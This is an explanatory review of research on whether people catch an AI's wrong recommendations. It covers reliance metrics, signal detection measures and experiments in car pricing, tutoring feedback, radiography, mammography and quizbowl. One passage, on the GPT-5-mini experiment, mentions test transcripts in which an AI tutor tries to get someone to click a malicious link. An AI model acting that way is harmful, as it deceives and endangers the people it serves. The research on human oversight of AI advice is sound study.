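# Does seeing an AI's correct decisions help people catch its incorrect ones?

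## What the question means and how error detection is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Dermatologists can work this way with images of skin lesions, and judges with estimates of who will be rearrested. A common reason for leaving the decision to a person is that they can override the system when it is wrong. Researchers study how well this works by giving people a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations and recording which ones they accept.

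Judging used-car prices is a simple example. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people real listings from a German sales site, each with photographs, technical details and an asking price. Each listing also showed whether GPT-5.1, a language model made by OpenAI, had judged the price "Reasonable" or "Overpriced". The participant then chose one of the same two answers. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers selected the listings so that the model was right on exactly three out of four. A participant who thinks a price looks high, but sees that the model judged it "Reasonable", has to decide whether the model is wrong about that listing.

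With the plainest display, participants accepted 67.8% of the AI's correct verdicts and rejected 43.8% of its incorrect ones. Another group saw a fuller display, with separate verdicts for the photographs and the technical details and a written explanation for each. That group accepted 77.4% of the correct verdicts but rejected only 35.4% of the incorrect ones. Its overall accuracy was still higher, at 66.9% against 61.8%. Across the four displays in the experiment, only the differences on correct verdicts were statistically significant. People can apparently make better decisions with more help from an AI while catching no more of its mistakes, or even fewer.

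### Three questions in one

"Does seeing correct answers help people catch incorrect ones?" can mean several things, and an experiment that answers one version of the question may be irrelevant to the others.

One meaning of the question is same-case help, or whether seeing the AI's answer to a case improves the person's decision on that case. Measuring this requires an unaided baseline, which is people's accuracy on the same cases without any AI output. The car experiment had no group without advice, so it measured the effect of adding a richer display but not the effect of the advice itself.

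Earlier cases might also help. After seeing twenty correct answers, a person might have a better sense of what a good answer looks like and so notice when the next one is off, or they might have stopped checking. To find out, researchers have to vary the track record, meaning the sequence of right and wrong answers a person has already seen from the AI, and then compare how people respond to the same later mistake. It also matters whether people get outcome feedback, meaning they learn the true answer after each decision. Participants in the car experiment did not, so they had little chance to learn which verdicts had been good.

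Studies can also measure lasting learning, meaning whether correct answers teach people to judge cases on their own. They do this by taking the AI away and testing how well people do. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between overreliance, a failure of judgment on a particular occasion, and overdependence, a longer pattern of substituting a system for one's own judgment and learning. They note that each can occur without the other. Someone who copies every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time will do very well on those cases, catch none of the system's errors, and perhaps learn nothing.

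### Sorting cases by whether the AI is right

All three questions require separate results for AI-right cases, where the AI's answer is correct, and AI-wrong cases, where it is incorrect. Over-reliance is accepting the AI's answer on an AI-wrong case, and under-reliance is rejecting its answer on an AI-right case. Error detection is rejecting the AI's answer on an AI-wrong case. These last three terms describe what people do, not how they feel. A person can distrust a system and still follow it, for instance to save time.

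Researchers often call the ideal "appropriate reliance". *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has not defined the term well. Under one common definition it reports, people rely appropriately when they agree with correct recommendations and disagree with incorrect ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments meant to measure appropriate reliance and found that their metrics varied widely. The most common was the accuracy of final decisions, used in 16 of the 22, but accuracy alone does not show whether people relied on the right answers.

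For example, suppose an AI gets 80 out of 100 cases right. Without help, people get 70% of those 80 cases right and 50% of the other 20. The table gives their results alone and under several assumptions about how seeing the AI's answers affects theirs.

| | Correct on the 80 AI-right cases | Correct on the 20 AI-wrong cases | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 56 (70%) | 10 (50%) | 66 |
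| With AI, same error detection | 72 (90%) | 10 (50%) | 82 |
| With AI, worse error detection | 72 (90%) | 6 (30%) | 78 |
| With AI, no error detection | 72 (90%) | 0 | 72 |
| Accepting every AI answer | 80 (100%) | 0 | 80 |

In the second row, accuracy rises by 16 points but error detection does not improve. In the third row, people catch four fewer of the AI's errors than they would have avoided alone, yet overall accuracy is still 12 points above the baseline. Even people who caught nothing would score six points above it. This happens because AI-right cases are four times as numerous, so a percentage point gained on them counts four times as much as a point lost on AI-wrong cases. Experiments tend to find clear gains on AI-right cases and little gain or a loss on AI-wrong ones, a pattern that usually looks like a success when judged by overall accuracy. Overall accuracy also gives every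 mistake the same weight, which is hard to defend where one missed error can do far more harm than several needless corrections.

### Four outcomes when person and AI disagree

A person whose final answer is correct may have changed a wrong answer after seeing the AI's, or may have had the right answer from the start. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates these cases with a procedure borrowed from research on human advisers. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. When there are two options and the participant's first answer differs from the AI's, there are four possible outcomes.

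| Person's first answer | AI's answer | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct switch |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first answer | Wrong refusal (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first answer | Correct refusal |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Wrong switch (over-reliance) |

Schemmer and colleagues build two ratios from these counts:

relative AI reliance = correct switches / (correct switches + wrong refusals)

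relative self-reliance = correct refusals / (correct refusals + wrong switches)

Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would score 1 on each. Both can be calculated from the adoption rate, which is the share who switch to the AI's answer after seeing it, among people whose first answer differed from the AI's. Relative AI reliance is the adoption rate on AI-right cases, and relative self-reliance is one minus the adoption rate on AI-wrong cases.

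Researchers have taken up these ratios quickly. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used relative AI reliance, nine used relative self-reliance, and 20 had people answer before and after seeing the advice. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out that many real jobs do not include an independent first decision, and that people who have committed to an answer may be slow to change it. When they reanalysed an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues (2022), they found that people who answered first accepted fewer AI answers, and were less accurate, than people who saw the advice straight away. But Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, argue that paid online participants who see the advice immediately have little reason to engage with the task, which can inflate over-reliance. Both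 concerns are reasonable, and adoption rates from two-step experiments may not carry over to workplaces where the AI's answer is on the screen from the beginning.

### What initial agreement leaves out

The ratios leave out every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's. If a person says a hotel review is fake, the AI's answer is also "fake", and the person sticks with it, no one can tell whether the advice had any influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes these cases for the same reason. The excluded share can be large. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos, and found that the person and the AI initially disagreed in only about a third of cases.

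This exclusion makes sense for studying reliance, but it removes cases that matter for studying error detection, as the 100-case example shows. Suppose there are two answer options and nobody abandons an answer the AI has confirmed. On the AI-right cases, people start with 24 wrong answers and end with eight, so they make 16 of 24 possible correct switches, and relative AI reliance is 0.67. On the AI-wrong cases, they start with ten right answers and, in the version where detection holds steady, keep all ten. Relative self-reliance is then 1.0 even though people missed half of the AI's errors, because the calculation leaves out the ten errors that they also made themselves.

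Relative self-reliance therefore measures how well people hold on to a correct answer when an AI contradicts it. Measuring how many of the AI's errors get past people requires a different figure, their accuracy on all cases where the AI is wrong, compared with the unaided baseline for the same cases.

### Rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one

With only two options, a person who rejects a wrong answer has chosen the right one, but with three or more, they can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, participants decided whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. A participant who chose influenza when the patient had a cold and the AI's answer was dengue would have detected the AI's error but still got the diagnosis wrong.

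Bo and colleagues gave participants difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, along with advice from the language model GPT-4o. Each question had five options, and about half of the advice was wrong by design. Participants got 36.0% right on their own and 46.1% after seeing the advice. They would have got 62.1% right if they had chosen the correct answer every time either their first answer or the AI's was correct. On the remaining 37.9%, both were wrong, so choosing between them could not have produced a correct answer. Someone who works out that the AI's answer is wrong and guesses among the other four options has a one in four chance of being right.

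Researchers differ in how they score cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice are both wrong, which affects comparisons between experiments. Schemmer and colleagues count rejecting the advice as correct only if the person's first answer was right. They also exclude cases where both were wrong but the person then reaches the right answer, because they regard this as collaboration rather than reliance. Bo and colleagues count any rejection of unhelpful advice as correct, even if the person ends up with a different wrong answer. A participant could therefore score highly on their version of relative self-reliance while getting few questions right. When a task has more than two options, it is safer to report separately how often people reject wrong AI answers and how often they reach the correct answer.

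### Better discrimination or more acceptance

When people accept more correct advice, they may have become better at telling it from incorrect advice, or more willing to accept any advice. Most AI systems in these experiments are right more often than wrong, so greater willingness alone raises people's accuracy.

Schoeffer and colleagues work this out for decisions with two options. Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right and a the share of its answers that a person accepts. A person who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones accepts the same share of both, so the expected accuracy is

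a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the person accepts a right answer plus the share in which they reject a wrong one. If the person accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, accepting more answers steadily raises accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accepting ten percentage points more of its answers adds four points of accuracy, even though the person is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

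People who accept an AI's answers equally often can also differ widely in accuracy. In another example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI gets seven out of ten cases right and a person accepts seven of its answers. If those are the seven right ones, the person scores 100%. If the three rejected answers were all right, the person scores 40%. A person choosing at random would average 58%. The same final accuracy can also come from opposite behavior. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two imaginary changes to an interface that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. One cuts acceptance from 50% to 30%, and people accept only right answers. The other raises acceptance to 90%, and people reject only right answers. An evaluation based only on accuracy would rate the two changes as equally good.

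Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, puts numbers on the distinction. The signal here is that the advice is correct. The hit rate H is the share of correct advice people accept, and the false alarm rate F is the share of incorrect advice they accept. If z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

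response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means that people accept correct and incorrect advice at the same rate. A negative c means that they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive c means that they lean towards refusing it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) supports this approach by arguing that accuracy and agreement rates cannot show whether an interface's design has changed how much evidence people require.

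Berger and colleagues applied the method to their ten datasets. When person and AI disagreed, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and kept their own correct answer against incorrect advice 80% of the time. The 80% figure alone overstates how well people detected errors, because they also kept their own answer 66% of the time when the advice was correct. Putting the pooled 34% and 80% rates into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means people were weak at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and strongly reluctant to switch. Berger and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

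In the 2023 hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 participants judged whether reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the selected reviews. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 71.9%, meaning that participants switched to incorrect advice 28% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that people could differentiate wrong advice to a high degree. But relative AI reliance was only 29.6%, so participants switched to correct advice about as rarely and hardly discriminated between the two. When the AI highlighted words to explain its answer, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9% and relative self-reliance fell to 69.5%, a drop well within chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did more than make people switch more often. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. If discrimination had not changed,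 relative self-reliance would have been about 63% instead of 69.5%, and their estimates have a standard error of about three points.

Later results look more like a general increase in acceptance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed important features, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues calculated that for each point participants gained in accepting correct verdicts, they lost 0.88 of a point in rejecting incorrect ones. A uniform rise in acceptance would have cost exactly one point. In signal detection terms, d′ went from about 0.31 to 0.38 between the plainest and the fullest display, while c moved from about −0.31 to −0.56. (These values are not comparable with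 those from Berger and colleagues, since the car buyers gave no first answer and the rates include cases where they would have agreed with the model anyway.)

The distinction also changes how the 100-case example should be read. Without seeing the AI's answers, people would choose the same answer as the AI on 70% of the cases it gets right and, with two options, on 50% of the cases it gets wrong. If seeing the answers only made people more willing to go along with them, people who accepted 90% of the right answers would also accept about 78% of the wrong ones. They would catch four or five of the 20 errors and still make between 76 and 77 correct decisions in total. If error detection instead stays at 50%, people accept many more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, so their discrimination has improved even though they catch no additional errors.

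Another problem is deciding what people are doing wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. The version of the example with 78 correct decisions contains one. People there accept 14 wrong answers and reject eight right ones, which suggests that they rely on the AI too much, yet accepting every answer would have given them 80 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and dividing the shortfall into the loss from accepting too many or too few of the AI's answers overall and the loss from misjudging which ones to accept. A person who struggles to pick out the bad answers will not gain much from a general warning to be more skeptical, because at 80% accuracy most of the answers the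 warning leads them to reject will be correct.

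## Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Seeing an AI's answer usually helps people when the AI is right, but when it is wrong, the reported effects range from a gain of about five percentage points to a loss of about thirty. These figures should be interpreted with care because researchers differ in what they count as a wrong AI answer, and some of the most striking experiments had no baseline of people working without advice.

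### Two suggested answers from GPT-5-mini

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions from nine existing tests. Some required finding an answer in a long story or on the web. Others were logic puzzles, graduate-level science problems, or transcripts in which an AI assistant might be behaving suspiciously. The AI was OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini, and its answer to each question was the one it gave most often in 20 attempts. The participants were lay people from an online pool of workers with experience evaluating AI output.

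To test whether assistance helps where it is most needed, the researchers selected the 122 questions on which the model was least confident. The model got 46 of them right and 76 wrong. One group of participants answered the questions without assistance. Another group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own.

On items the AI got right, people's accuracy was 43.5% without its suggestions and 60.9% with them, a gain of 17.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 29.0). On items the AI got wrong, their accuracy was 19.3% without the suggestions and 24.6% with them, a gain of 5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7). Only the first gain is statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as over-reliance and argue that seeing the AI's answers limits what people can contribute on the items where their judgment matters most.

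However, a significant gain and a non-significant one may not differ from each other. Xu and colleagues tested each gain against zero, which does not answer that question, but their intervals allow a rough check. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are about 5.9 points for the AI-right items and 3.8 for the AI-wrong items. If the two estimates are independent, then

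difference between the gains = 17.4 − 5.3 = 12.1 points

standard error = √(5.9² + 3.8²) ≈ 7.0 points

and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to 25.9. The data lean towards a larger gain on AI-right items but do not rule out equal gains. An experiment would need between two and three times as many responses to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Even this interval may be too narrow, since it treats every response as independent although only 46 people gave the assisted answers.

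The result also depends on how one measures a gain. People started from much lower accuracy on the AI-wrong items, where the rise from 19.3% to 24.6% multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.4. On the AI-right items, the suggestions multiplied the odds by about 2.0. The ratio of these figures is about 1.5 (95% interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9), so the evidence for a difference is weaker on this scale. Counting mistakes avoided makes the difference look much larger, because wrong answers fell by about 31% on the AI-right items and about 7% on the AI-wrong items.

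A bigger problem is how the researchers decided which items were AI-wrong. They classified each item by the model's most common answer over 20 attempts, but the two suggestions came from a separate request, in which the model could also search the web. A suggestion could therefore be correct on an AI-wrong item, and this seems to have happened often. On AI-wrong items, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time, and 22% of the answers they adopted were correct. When they rejected the suggestions, they were right 28.9% of the time. By these figures, more than half of the assisted group's correct answers on AI-wrong items were adopted suggestions. Some of the 5.3-point gain, and perhaps all of it, may therefore have nothing to do with error detection.

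Xu and colleagues also examined items on which neither suggestion was correct, this time among all 191 low-confidence items, including those they had set aside for tuning their methods. On 15 of these, most people were right without assistance, but most were wrong with it. Some of the 15 were subjective, such as questions about the humor of cartoon captions, and others were tedious, such as deeply nested logical expressions. On 18 other items, most assisted participants were right despite seeing two wrong suggestions. Often one of the suggestions was nearly right, and people could check and correct it. Assistance can therefore have a small average effect on items the AI gets wrong while considerably reducing accuracy on some of them and possibly improving it on others.

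All participants, including those in the comparison group, could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding GPT-5-mini's suggestions to whatever help people found for themselves.

In a further condition with 59 participants, GPT-5-mini divided each of the same questions into subtasks, answered them, and flagged those where its confidence was low. Participants answered the flagged subtasks and could correct the others, and the model then combined the results into a final answer. Accuracy was 7.7 points lower than without assistance on the AI-right items and 1.2 points higher on the AI-wrong items, but neither difference was significant. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier asymmetry disappeared because people answered the subtasks without seeing the model's answers, but their description of the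 interface says that each subtask appeared with the AI's proposed answer.

A more likely explanation is that the method failed on a large share of the AI-right items. When the question was whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, GPT-5-mini tended to write subtasks about the conversation's topic and leave out the question itself. For example, given a transcript in which an AI tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link, it produced ten subtasks about gardening. The method got all 17 test items about deception wrong. The model's ordinary answer was right on 14 of them, and those 14 make up almost a third of the AI-right items. Since the model also wrote the final answers, this condition is weak evidence of how people respond to advice.

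### Experiments in which wrong advice lowered accuracy

The effect of wrong advice is easier to see in tasks with only two options. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Praise counted as effective if it acknowledged something specific the student had done, especially effort, and avoided generic compliments. Each participant judged 20 examples without AI and 20 with each of four displays. One display showed only GPT-4's verdict, and the others added written reasoning, highlighted text, or both. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right on 16 of every 20 examples.

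Without AI, the tutors were right on 74.9% of the cases the AI got right and 48.4% of the cases it got wrong. When they saw only the AI's verdict, these figures changed to 79.4% and 34.0%. Lay participants went from 77.7% to 86.6% on the cases the AI got right and from 46.4% to 24.5% on the cases it got wrong. Wrong verdicts lowered the tutors' accuracy by 14.4 points and the lay participants' by 21.9 points, far more than right verdicts raised either group's accuracy. Across the two groups, people made significantly more errors on the cases the AI got wrong with each of the four displays than without AI.

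Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 69.6% to 70.3% for tutors and from 71.4% to 74.2% for lay participants, because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong. Both groups remained below the 80% they would have scored by accepting every AI verdict. If each group responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the gains and losses would cancel out at an AI accuracy of about 76% for tutors and 71% for lay participants.

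People agreed with GPT-4 more often after seeing its verdicts, and their agreement depended less on whether it was right. Before seeing any verdict, tutors chose the same answer as GPT-4 on 74.9% of the cases it got right and 51.6% of the cases it got wrong, a difference of 23 points. After seeing the verdicts, they agreed with 79.4% of the right ones and 66.0% of the wrong ones, a difference of 13 points. For lay participants, the difference shrank from 24 points to 11. In both groups, d′, a signal detection measure of how well people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, fell from about 0.65 to about 0.41.

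Written reasoning made people more likely to accept the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong, while highlighting had no significant effect on either. With reasoning and highlighting together, lay participants caught only 16.1% of the AI's errors. The tutors followed fewer wrong verdicts than lay participants, but they also rejected more right ones and were less accurate overall. The groups had performed about equally well without AI, so the tutors' resistance may have come more from confidence in their training than from better judgment. One limitation is that each display included only four cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers also made the first five verdicts correct so that early errors would not undermine participants' confidence in the AI.

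Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found smaller losses. In 2021 they gave X-ray examinations of hands, arms and elbows to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take medical images and, in the United Kingdom, sometimes interpret them. Each person received three examinations at random from a set of 21 and decided whether each showed an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, then its verdict and its confidence as a percentage. The AI had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

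After seeing both kinds of feedback, students' accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points and radiographers' by 14.7 on examinations the AI got right. On examinations the AI got wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and radiographers' fell by 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. The researchers report that the change across both groups was significant for the examinations the AI got right but not for those it got wrong. The final figures for the examinations it got wrong come from 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, so the radiographers' 4.3-point loss amounts to fewer than two decisions.

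The figures from before and after the feedback are not quite comparable, either. Participants first judged single images, then made their final judgments on whole examinations of two or more images. Seeing the other images could have changed their accuracy regardless of what the AI told them. More than 40% of participants also used a mobile phone, which is poorly suited to looking for fractures.

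Much larger effects appear in research on mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were incorrect.

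| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. But these differences don't measure how much accuracy the radiologists lost compared with working alone, because they saw a suggestion every time. If the inexperienced readers would have got 60% right by themselves, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. If they would have got 40% right, the gain was 40 points and the loss was 20. Some of the difference could also come from the mammograms, if those with wrong suggestions were harder to rate. The experiment is still good evidence that wrong advice can sway experienced readers.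 Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

A smaller study in the same review did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they read without it, and 39% when they read with it. The AI's mistake in these cases was failing to mark anything, so readers can apparently be misled even when the AI makes no false statement. The researchers deliberately chose cases with many AI errors, so the size of the drop may be different in ordinary screening.

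Researchers have since found that wrong advice from language models can also affect physicians' reasoning. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult a language model. One group received the model's suggestions unaltered. The other group, whose suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases, reasoned less accurately than the first.

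The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so we cannot tell whether the training reduced the effect. The comparison group received the model's normal advice, so the physicians who received errors may have done worse partly because they lacked good advice and partly because they followed bad advice. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

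### Quiz teams that were rarely misled

People do not always give up correct answers so easily. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced players of quizbowl, an academic trivia game, in two tournaments. The players formed nine teams. Before each round or game, every team picked two AI teammates from a pool of systems built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the questions that allowed discussion, the human players first agreed on an answer. They then saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation, and decided on a final answer.

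The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, and someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have scored 77.6%. The people and AIs together therefore did better than either alone.

When a team was wrong and at least one AI had the right answer, the team failed to adopt it only 3.9% of the time. Teams that were right to begin with switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time.

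The 1.7% figure overstates how well the teams resisted wrong advice, because it covers all the questions they initially got right, including the many on which at least one AI agreed with them. When neither AI supported their correct answer, teams abandoned it 12.9% of the time (8 of 62 cases). That is lower than the 20% that Berger and colleagues found across their ten datasets, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 23%. Gor and colleagues also list 998 chances to be helped and 666 correct first answers, which add up to more than the 1,440 decisions they report, so small differences between their rates are not very reliable.

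The rate of missed help was low because in about half of all cases, teams had no answer or were not confident in the one they had, and they then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. Teams that were confident but wrong missed 16.9% of their chances to be corrected. They did worst when one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other had the right one, keeping a wrong answer in 20 out of 31 cases. When no human or AI answer was right at first, teams found the correct one only 5.5% of the time.

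The players had two AI teammates and could see whether the AIs agreed, a cue that people in most experiments lack. One of the researchers, who had experience of trivia tournaments, watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave for changing an answer. Among cases where the team faced a real choice and a correct answer was available, teams went along with an answer that both AIs shared 55% of the time, and this answer was always right. That record is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers counted only cases where someone was right, so if both AIs gave the same answer and the team's own answer was wrong, the shared answer had to be correct.

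The remaining cases are more informative about which cues are worth trusting.

| How the team chose when it did not follow AI agreement | Share of these choices | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Their own knowledge of the subject | 75.2% | 90.9% |
| An AI's explanation | 9.8% | 83.3% |
| No clear basis | 7.2% | 50.0% |
| An AI's reputation | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| An AI's confidence score | 3.6% | 54.5% |

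Players did best when they could judge the suggestions by what they already knew. Many may have recognized a correct answer they had failed to recall. Relying on confidence scores was hardly better than choosing at random, partly because the AI systems came from different developers and a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. However, the categories other than subject knowledge contain few cases, and the teams chose which cue to use, so they may have used some cues more often on easier questions.

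The researchers also measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations. The presence of quotation marks predicted with 70% accuracy which of two explanations players would choose, and similarity to the question's wording did so with 66% accuracy. Neither predicted well whether the answer was correct. The best predictors of correctness were another language model's ratings of qualities such as how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76%) and how well it cited specific clues as evidence (74%). Only the use of such evidence was among the best predictors of both correctness and players' choices. Players seem to have preferred explanations that looked well supported, some of which actually were.

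Teams showed signs of improving with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournaments. The players were enthusiasts competing for prizes, and they could discuss each answer with teammates. A radiographer reading three examinations on a phone, or an online participant judging a hundred examples of praise, has less reason and less opportunity to think hard about the AI's answer.

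### Why following right advice more often is not enough

An earlier experiment seems to offer more direct evidence that people can detect an AI's errors. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues asked 300 online participants to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Some participants made their predictions alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw both the prediction and an explanation of it. The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending. After each case, all participants learned whether they had been right.

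Participants followed the AI's correct predictions significantly more often than its incorrect ones, especially on the income task. Explanations made no significant difference. Alufaisan and colleagues conclude that people had some ability to recognize when the AI was wrong. But only 14 of the 200 people who saw the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. Seeing the predictions improved accuracy on the income task but had no significant effect on the reoffending task.

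The later tutoring experiment shows why the difference in following rates is weak evidence of error detection. Participants agreed with GPT-4's right verdicts much more often than with its wrong ones even when they had not seen any verdicts. This will happen whenever people are better than chance at a task, because their own correct answers will match the AI's. Following rates should therefore be compared with how often the same people would have agreed with the AI without seeing its answer. Alufaisan and colleagues had a group without AI, but they did not divide its results by whether the AI's hidden prediction was right. Their participants may have been detecting errors, or they may have been making many of the decisions they would have made anyway.

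In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people adopted the AI's suggestions 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. An unknown part of this gap would have existed without the suggestions, so not all of it shows that people could tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

### Comparing gains and losses

In a task with two options, if people simply accept the AI's answer more often, their accuracy rises when the AI is right and falls when it is wrong. The tutoring experiment is the clearest evidence that people are often no more selective than this. The change in accuracy was better on AI-right cases than on AI-wrong cases by about 19 points for tutors and 31 for lay participants when they saw only the verdict. Both differences are more than twice their standard errors, even under cautious assumptions, but the 12-point difference in the GPT-5-mini experiment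 could be due to chance.

Accuracy on AI-wrong items did not fall when people saw GPT-5-mini's suggestions, but this does not show that the suggestions were safer. People were right on only 19.3% of those items without assistance, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and some of the suggestions they saw were correct. In the tutoring and radiography experiments, people started at between 46% and 69% on AI-wrong cases, so their accuracy could fall much further.

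Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. When the AI was wrong, tutors lost less accuracy than lay participants, qualified radiographers lost less than students, and very experienced radiologists did better than inexperienced ones. But the difference between radiographers and students could easily be chance, and the tutors' caution also meant they gained less from correct verdicts.

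The table covers the experiments that measured accuracy both with and without the AI's output. Figures in brackets are changes in percentage points. The breast screening figures are median sensitivity on cancers that the AI missed.

| Experiment and group | AI-right cases | AI-wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, two suggested answers | 43.5% to 60.9% (+17.4) | 19.3% to 24.6% (+5.3) |
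| Xu and colleagues, subtasks | 43.5% to 35.8% (−7.7) | 19.3% to 20.5% (+1.2) |
| Chen and colleagues, tutors, verdict only | 74.9% to 79.4% (+4.5) | 48.4% to 34.0% (−14.4) |
| Chen and colleagues, lay people, verdict only | 77.7% to 86.6% (+8.9) | 46.4% to 24.5% (−21.9) |
| Chen and colleagues, tutors, reasoning and highlights | 74.9% to 84.0% (+9.1) | 48.4% to 28.2% (−20.2) |
| Chen and colleagues, lay people, reasoning and highlights | 77.7% to 91.7% (+14.0) | 46.4% to 16.1% (−30.3) |
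| Rainey and colleagues, students | 44.3% to 57.3% (+13.0) | 59.0% to 49.4% (−9.6) |
| Rainey and colleagues, radiographers | 50.5% to 65.2% (+14.7) | 68.6% to 64.3% (−4.3) |
| Breast-screening readers, in Sánchez | – | 71% to 39% (−32) |

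## Errors that people and AI share

In the praise-judging experiment, the cases that GPT-4 got wrong were also harder for the tutors, even before they saw any of its judgments. A blurred photograph or an ambiguous sentence can be hard for both people and models to judge, so people may do badly on cases the AI gets wrong even when they don't defer to it.

Cases that are hard for both people and AI can distort measures of over-reliance. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as over-reliance whenever the participant and the AI both got the case wrong. By that definition, the tutors' over-reliance was already about 52% when they had no AI output to rely on, compared with 66% when they saw the AI's verdict.

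### How often people and AI make the same mistakes

A study of wildlife photographs gives a rough estimate of how much human and AI errors overlap. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) compared an AI model with volunteers who had labeled images from automatic cameras for the Snapshot Serengeti project. In judging whether an image contained an animal, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 99.4% of the time, so both were wrong on 0.6% of images. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only about 0.1% (3.9% of 2.8%). The volunteers had worked without the AI, so its influence cannot explain the overlap.

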